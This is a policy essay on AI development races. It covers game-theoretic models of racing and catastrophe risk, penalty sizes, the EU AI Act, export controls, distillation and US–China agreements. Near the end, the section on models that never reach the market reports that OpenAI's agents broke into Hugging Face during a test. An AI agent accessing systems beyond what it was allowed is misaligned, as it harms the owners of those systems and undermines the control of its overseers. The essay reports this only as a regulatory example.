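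An ideal form of open source would slow developers as much as a common rule would. If every developer published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each would also bear the full danger of its research, because its findings would advance all of them. Gan points out that real releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals. Publishing a model's weights months after training would therefore remove only part of the competition and make the model available to people who want to misuse it.

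Gan also reports a case in which racing brings a 25% chance of catastrophe. The common rule then lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap, compared with 65% in the main case, so making developers bear the danger they create becomes relatively more important. If the risk from racing is below about 12%, developers do not choose the assumed pace, however strong the contest is. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. The survey questions do not cover exactly this scenario, but the model's main results are not a reliable guide for anyone who accepts figures that low.

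### How large the penalty would have to be

Gan does not calculate a penalty, but the formulas imply one. Suppose a regulator charges each developer for every month by which it arrives before the date under the common rule. To remove the gain from speeding up, the charge has to be

κ(N − 1)π/N + r(1 − 1/N)

as a share of what the developer expects to be worth. The first part cancels its better odds of winning the prize, and the second makes up for the danger it imposes on others. In the main case the charge is about 2.7% a month. A developer that expected to be worth $500 billion would owe roughly $13 billion for each month, more than 400 times the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day for one violation. In the lower-risk case the charge is about 0.5%, or $2.5 billion a month, which is still around 80 times that maximum.

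In this model, a penalty can therefore outweigh the value of arriving first, but it would have to be far larger than any penalty now before Congress. It would also be a tax on speed, which a regulator could collect before any harm occurred. Officials would need to know when each developer reached a given capability, and a developer that expected to become too powerful for the government to collect from would ignore the tax. Rewards look less practical, since paying three such developers $13 billion each for every month they waited would cost about $480 billion a year, nearly five times what the US government spends on information technology.

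Regulators might find it easier to shrink the prize for arriving first than to outweigh it with penalties or rewards. If the prize made up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the developers in Gan's model would spend 8.4% of their computing power on research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. Making the contest half as sensitive to arrival dates has almost the same effect. Regulators could try to weaken the contest by making it easy for customers to move their data and software to a later, better model. They could also require a windfall clause, under which a developer shares very large profits. Tan finds that such sharing can remove the incentive to deploy too early, though a developer would have to believe that the winner would pay.

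### A waiting period that makes developers hurry

The form of a common rule matters as well as its strength. In Qi's model, two developers choose when to release a product that gets better and safer as they work on it, and the first to release takes 70% of the market. Competition makes them release at time 0.38 (in arbitrary units), while the best time for society is 2.64.

Suppose the law requires a wait of 0.19 between declaring a model finished and releasing it, and the developer cannot change the model in the meantime. Each developer still wants to release before its rival, so they now race to declare their models finished. Both declare at 0.19 and release at 0.38, the same release date as before, but the model's quality is 17% of the maximum instead of 32%.

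A tax equal to the harm would delay release to 0.78 and close 54% of the gap in social welfare. It would not close the rest, because the first developer would still get the larger share of the market. A minimum safety standard could close the whole gap if officials knew where to set it and could measure whether a model met it.

Qi's result depends on freezing the model during the wait. If developers could keep improving it, the same wait would make it better. Amodei's proposed wait would let developers keep working on a new model's safeguards, so Qi's warning applies more to a review that requires an unchanged model. Qi also assumes that further development always makes a model safer. That assumption fits an unfinished product with errors still to fix, but Gan's is more plausible for a system that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

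### Two rivals or many

More competitors usually make these races worse. In Qi's model, developers release earlier as their number grows. In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. Each extra developer gives the others another rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the danger that each one bears. For these figures, Gan holds the total danger at a given pace constant as the number of developers grows. If every new developer adds danger of its own, each may do less research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tested.

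Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds the opposite when there are more than two competitors. In the model, the chance of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless player. A more careful player loses ground without making anyone safer, so all players end up equally reckless. With more players, a small increase in recklessness is less likely to decide who wins. The relevant factor is (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players, and it falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five. If the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe, two is the most dangerous number of players.

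Polborn also helped write the 2026 paper in which a more fragmented market increases the danger, so the results conflict because their assumptions differ. Adding firms has a different effect when they split a fixed pool of resources than when each brings its own product and only the riskiest product matters. Because the models conflict, regulators should not use them as a reason to encourage AI companies to merge. Polborn's other result is more useful for setting penalties. If the player who most wants to win sets the level of risk for everybody, a fine just large enough to deter the average developer will fail.

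### How much arriving first is really worth

All these results depend on what the loser gets. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes this explicit in a model of two countries, where a safe winner receives 1 and a safe loser receives 1 − W. The safe loser gets nothing if W is 1 and as much as the safe winner if W is 0.

Suppose, as in the two-developer example, that racing raises a developer's chance of beating a careful rival from 50% to 80%, and that a race ends safely 85% of the time. If the winner's payoff is 1 and the loser's is 1 − W, two careful developers each expect 1 − 0.5W. A developer that races against a careful rival expects 0.85 × (1 − 0.2W), which is higher only if W is above about 0.45. So if the loser keeps more than about 55% of the winner's payoff, a developer that trusts its rival to be careful does better by being careful too. But if the rival races anyway, and a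 second racer adds no further danger, racing is better whenever W is above zero. A smaller gap between winning and losing therefore reduces the need for penalties, but developers still need to trust each other to be careful.

In today's market, developers can apparently do well without arriving first. At least two, Anthropic and Google, have built large AI businesses although neither was first with a popular chatbot. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its revenue still grew rapidly. Leads have also been short, as Kimi K3's coding results and Amodei's estimate of the gaps suggest. Qi notes that OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic all released new frontier models in November 2025, and that Epoch AI, a research group, had counted 12 developers with very large models by the middle of that year.

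Revenue does not guarantee profit, though, and 12 developers with large models may not all have many paying customers. Developers also act as if being overtaken were serious. According to Qi, Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" inside OpenAI in December 2025 after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests. The episode suggests that an early lead offers little lasting protection, but it also shows how quickly losing a lead can change a company's priorities.

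The better reason to expect a large prize is that the next stage may differ from the market so far. In Gan's scenario, AI speeds up the research that produces its successors, and the second half of the progress takes only about three months. A developer with a three-month lead would finish when its rival was halfway there. Even so, in Gan's model of the contest, a developer three months ahead of two tied rivals has only a 38.5% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three were tied. The race in that model is fast even if the first to arrive does not take everything, because small advantages add up and each developer ignores most of the danger it creates.

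### What to watch before choosing a rule

Anthropic's delay is an early test of the gain from speed. If its next model arrives six weeks late and its customers stay, or soon return, W is probably small for ordinary products, and liability or modest rewards could persuade developers to take much more care. If customers leave for good, those measures would have to be much larger, and a common limit would look better. One company's experience could be misleading, since Anthropic's customers may be unusually loyal or its rivals may have nothing better to sell.

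The gap between developers matters more as AI does more of the research. Evaluators could record how many months each follower takes to match the leader on the same tests, counting models that companies use only internally. A gap that stayed at three months would suggest that followers can still compete, which would be a reason to use liability and rewards. If the gap grew from three months to six and then twelve, no fine a court is likely to impose would outweigh the value of arriving first, and regulators would need to set a limit before the gap became permanent.

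It would also help to know how rivals respond when one developer visibly slows down. In Gan's model, when companies start nearly level, rivals slow down too only if the prize is large enough compared with the companies' other value. Otherwise, they speed up. If OpenAI and Google lengthened their own testing during Anthropic's delay, rewarding the first developer to hold back might make the whole industry more careful. If they released sooner instead, paying Anthropic to wait would mostly help its competitors.

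For liability, the most useful evidence would be developers changing how they work after a large damages award or a sharp rise in insurance premiums. Longer testing and later releases would show that the cost had influenced the people who set the schedule. If developers paid and kept the same schedule, that would support Trout's doubt that even having $80 billion at stake would change much.

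## Whether a rule works when some competitors are outside its reach

A tax on speed that only Washington could collect would not slow a developer in Beijing. In the two-developer example, if a rule makes one developer careful while a foreign rival stays fast, the careful one gets 10 and the rival gets 70. The rival can still cause accidents, and it is now the likely winner. If the prize is a lasting lead in a technology with military uses, the country that passed the rule could be worse off than without it.

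Open-weight models make the problem harder. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it. If a foreign open-weight model is nearly as capable as the best American ones, criminals can use it regardless of the safeguards American law requires.

People who want strict rules also take competitors outside those rules' reach seriously. In its case for export controls, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants America to lead but does not support the controls. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "America must win the global AI competition." He wants the world to build its AI on American technology and defends open models, which he says help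 researchers improve safety.

### How far the followers trail

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to late 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, have been catching up. Epoch AI put them an average of four months behind the best closed models in early 2026. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes a British government institute that found a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

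After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that the race had been reset overnight. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, found that the model trailed the leading American models in cyber tests. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target software in 41 tasks, while the leading American models averaged 20 successes. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for those models. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

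Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March 2026 and said it had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. These figures are hard to interpret because a small difference in score can represent months of work. Epoch AI's four-month gap was 8 points, or 5% of the leading model's score of about 158. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were also 8 points apart. Most recently, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could instead widen, with Chinese models falling up to nine months behind.

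A lead of this size gives American developers some room to slow down. If they are seven months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 14 months. A four-month lead would last eight months, which is less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for studying today's models. These estimates leave out the stronger models that American companies have in reserve.

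### Rules for makers and rules for sellers

A government can regulate a product where companies make it or where they sell it. A rule for makers covers every factory in the country, including those that export, but no factory abroad. A rule for sellers covers everything sold in the country, wherever it was made. California's highway contracts and the GSA's car standards were rules for sellers, but each applied only to sales to a single customer. A market-access rule applies to all sales in a market.

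In the two-developer example, care becomes the better choice once customers who make up more than a quarter of the market insist on it. The same threshold applies to a foreign developer if governments let only careful developers sell to that share of the market. The European Union accounts for roughly a sixth of the world economy and the United States for about a quarter. If AI spending followed the same pattern, the EU alone could not make a foreign developer take precautions this costly, but the two together could. A smaller market would be enough for precautions that cost less, such as an outside evaluation.

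The calculation assumes that the prize is sales. A developer that expects to gain far more from reaching some capability first, or a government that wants that capability for its army, may not mind losing European customers.

### How ports changed ships they did not register

Shipping regulators have faced competitors outside their reach for a century. A ship follows the safety law of the country where its owner registers it. American owners began moving ships to Panama's register in the 1920s, and Liberia opened a register in 1948. Both countries earned fees from each ship and had little reason to be strict. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil.

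European governments could not change Liberian law, but ships registered in Liberia needed to use European ports. In 1982, 14 maritime authorities each agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at their ports, and to detain unsafe ones until the owners repaired them. They treated ships from countries that had not signed the safety treaties no more leniently. Since 2011, the authorities have aimed to inspect every ship that visits the region, and they inspect the riskiest ships most often.

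In a 2008 paper, Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff used Swedish ship inspections from 1996 to 2001 to estimate that an inspection reduced the number of faults found at the next one by 63%. Safety probably improved by less than that, because owners may have repaired mainly what inspectors check, and the worst ships may have stopped visiting Sweden.

The United States went further after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 applied to tankers registered in any country if they operated in American waters. New tankers had to have double hulls, so that a rock could pierce the outer hull without reaching the oil. Existing single-hull tankers had to leave the trade on a schedule that depended on their age and size, mostly by 2010.

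Royal Dutch/Shell said in 1990 that its own tankers would stop carrying oil to most American ports, mainly because of the law's liability rules, but other owners took the work. In 1994 the mutual insurers that covered most of the world's ships refused to provide the financial guarantees the law required. New insurers offered the guarantees before the deadline, and oil shipments continued.

The rule also spread. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a similar standard for new tankers worldwide, though it allowed some other designs. After two more wrecks off France and Spain, governments brought forward the date for retiring single-hull ships. A tanker can work for 25 years, and one that could not enter American ports would have been harder to hire out or resell.

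The American law requiring double hulls reduced oil spills, but most of the decline in spills came before it. ITOPF, the tanker owners' spill-response organisation, counts about 25 spills a year of more than 700 tonnes in the 1970s, nine in the 1980s, eight in the 1990s, three in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The early fall was probably due to earlier treaties, better navigation and a drop in oil shipments. Comparing accidents is a better way to measure the effect of double hulls. Using American records from 2001 to 2008, Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin estimated that a double hull reduced the average size of a spill by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges.

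The law did not control what tankers did elsewhere, and a port's rules can change how an owner builds a ship only if the owner wants to use that port. Congress barred the *Exxon Valdez* from the Alaskan sound it had polluted, but the ship carried oil in other parts of the world for years under new names. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance have carried Russian oil to buyers in Asia, largely avoiding Western ports.

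### What Europe requires of models made elsewhere

The EU's AI Act applies the same idea to AI by covering any developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, even if it has no office there. According to the European Commission, every such developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If a model poses "systemic risks", its developer must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

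The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Even this lower threshold may miss important models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and Kimi K2.5 about 6 × 10²⁴. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Unless it does so, a developer who releases such a model under a free and open licence doesn't even have to give regulators the technical documentation.

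Chinese developers may also fall below American revenue thresholds. Z.ai, which made one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026). California's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. A threshold meant to protect small companies can therefore exempt the foreign competitor that most worries the law's critics.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, fine developers and order them to reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's August rate of revenue, 3% would be almost $2 billion, more than five times what the FRONTIER Act could charge for a violation that lasted a year. A rule in force since 10 August, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and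 Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how developers must give access to their models and how the Commission appoints independent experts.

The Commission used its powers quickly but gently. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission did not name the recipients, but Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that it left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. On 11 September a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). It does not appear to have fined a developer or recalled a model yet.

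The AI Office also has few people to enforce the rules. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and Agence Europe counts 40 people working on safety among the office's 140. These officials have to work out what a safe model is while they enforce the rules, whereas port inspectors can rely on decades of agreed standards for hulls and lifeboats.

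Developers have kept products out of Europe before. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but to the EU only in July. A year later Meta said it would withhold its next Llama models that could process images from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. But both disputes were mainly about privacy law, and it is hard to find a frontier model that a developer has clearly withheld because of the AI Act's safety duties. The evidence is limited because enforcement is four months old and, as Cornelißen notes, the Commission would not discuss which model versions are available in Europe.

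### Models that never reach the market

The EU AI Act mostly applies once a developer puts a model on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before then. A model that a company uses only to build its successor may therefore stay outside the Act. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高雅, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

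Europe could reach further by making access to its market depend on how a company developed its models. It already requires importers of steel and cement to account for the carbon that foreign factories emitted in making them. A similar rule for AI could require any developer selling in Europe to show that it had observed a waiting period before using its newest model for research. Inspectors would need access to computers in California or Hangzhou, which neither the American nor the Chinese government would welcome.

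A recall of an open-weight model would be only partly effective. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits each, those parameters would fill 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Most people who use a model that large will rent it from a hosting company, which a regulator can give orders to. But a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group can run its own copy.

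Restricting American open-weight models would not remove Chinese ones. Amodei says he has "never advocated" a ban on open weights (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026), but Anthropic did not join Google and OpenAI in signing the industry's July letter against restrictions.

### Protecting a leader that slows down

If followers depend on the leader, the leader can slow down more than the earlier calculation suggests and still stay ahead. Followers may depend on it through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Suppose Chinese developers get half of their speed from copying American models and half from their own research. If American developers slow to half speed, the Chinese slow to three quarters, and a seven-month lead lasts 28 months instead of 14. If the Americans also block the copying, both move at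 half speed and the lead does not shrink.

Nobody knows how much distillation has narrowed the gap between Chinese and US models. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, from The Next Web, reports that three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation in September 2026. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at other tasks. This is plausible because a model learns little from answers that another model refuses to give.

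Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique, and their defense has some merit. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. American developers also trained their models on books and websites without asking most of the writers. China does regulate its own AI companies. Since August 2023, it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, though its rules focus on content and, like Europe's, exempt models that a company does not offer to the public.

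The other protection is export controls on chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Anthropic argues that computing power is the most important ingredient of frontier AI and that these controls defend the democracies' lead. But Brookings finds that the resulting scarcity has pushed Chinese developers to get more out of each chip. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and that dozens of other Chinese companies build competitive models.

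Smugglers are also evading the controls. Huang admitted to the committee that they are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), and senators from both parties pressed him on it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Both sides of the American debate have money at stake, since Nvidia would gain from selling more chips and Anthropic from weaker Chinese rivals. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, who themselves complain of the shortage, but any estimate of the delay in months is a guess because there is no unrestricted China to compare with.

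China has long objected that the United States uses national security as an excuse to hold back Chinese development. To China, a plan in which American companies slow down while their government restricts China's access to chips means accepting second place in return for safety that both countries would enjoy. A Chinese leader could therefore refuse it even if he or she took the dangers as seriously as Amodei does.

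### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the White House and the Chinese State Council. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The channel does not oblige either country to slow down, but it could help if an AI agent from one country attacked a network in the other and each government suspected the other of ordering it.

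*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on "minimum guardrails" at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after Washington had tightened its chip restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement released after the talks included that promise (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026), and neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Two years earlier, Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision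 to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing.

If two countries agreed to limit training, each would want proof that the other was obeying, so a statement alone would not be enough. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one way to provide that proof. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training. Developers would keep records that let inspectors check those copies against the declared training run, and governments would track who owned the chips.

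Large training runs are hard to hide because they need many chips, which use a great deal of electricity and cooling. A run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days takes about 29,000 chips if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Smaller runs, like those behind most of the Claude models released in 2026, are easier to conceal. Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread over several sites.

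Arms control offers some encouragement. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory for years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But missiles are easier to count than chips smuggled through other countries. Inspectors would have to find those chips before they could verify a limit, and the chips' owners would have good reason to hide them while the export controls remained. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, whose numbers Washington can only estimate. The United States might therefore have to offer China legal access to some chips in exchange for an honest count of all the chips it has.
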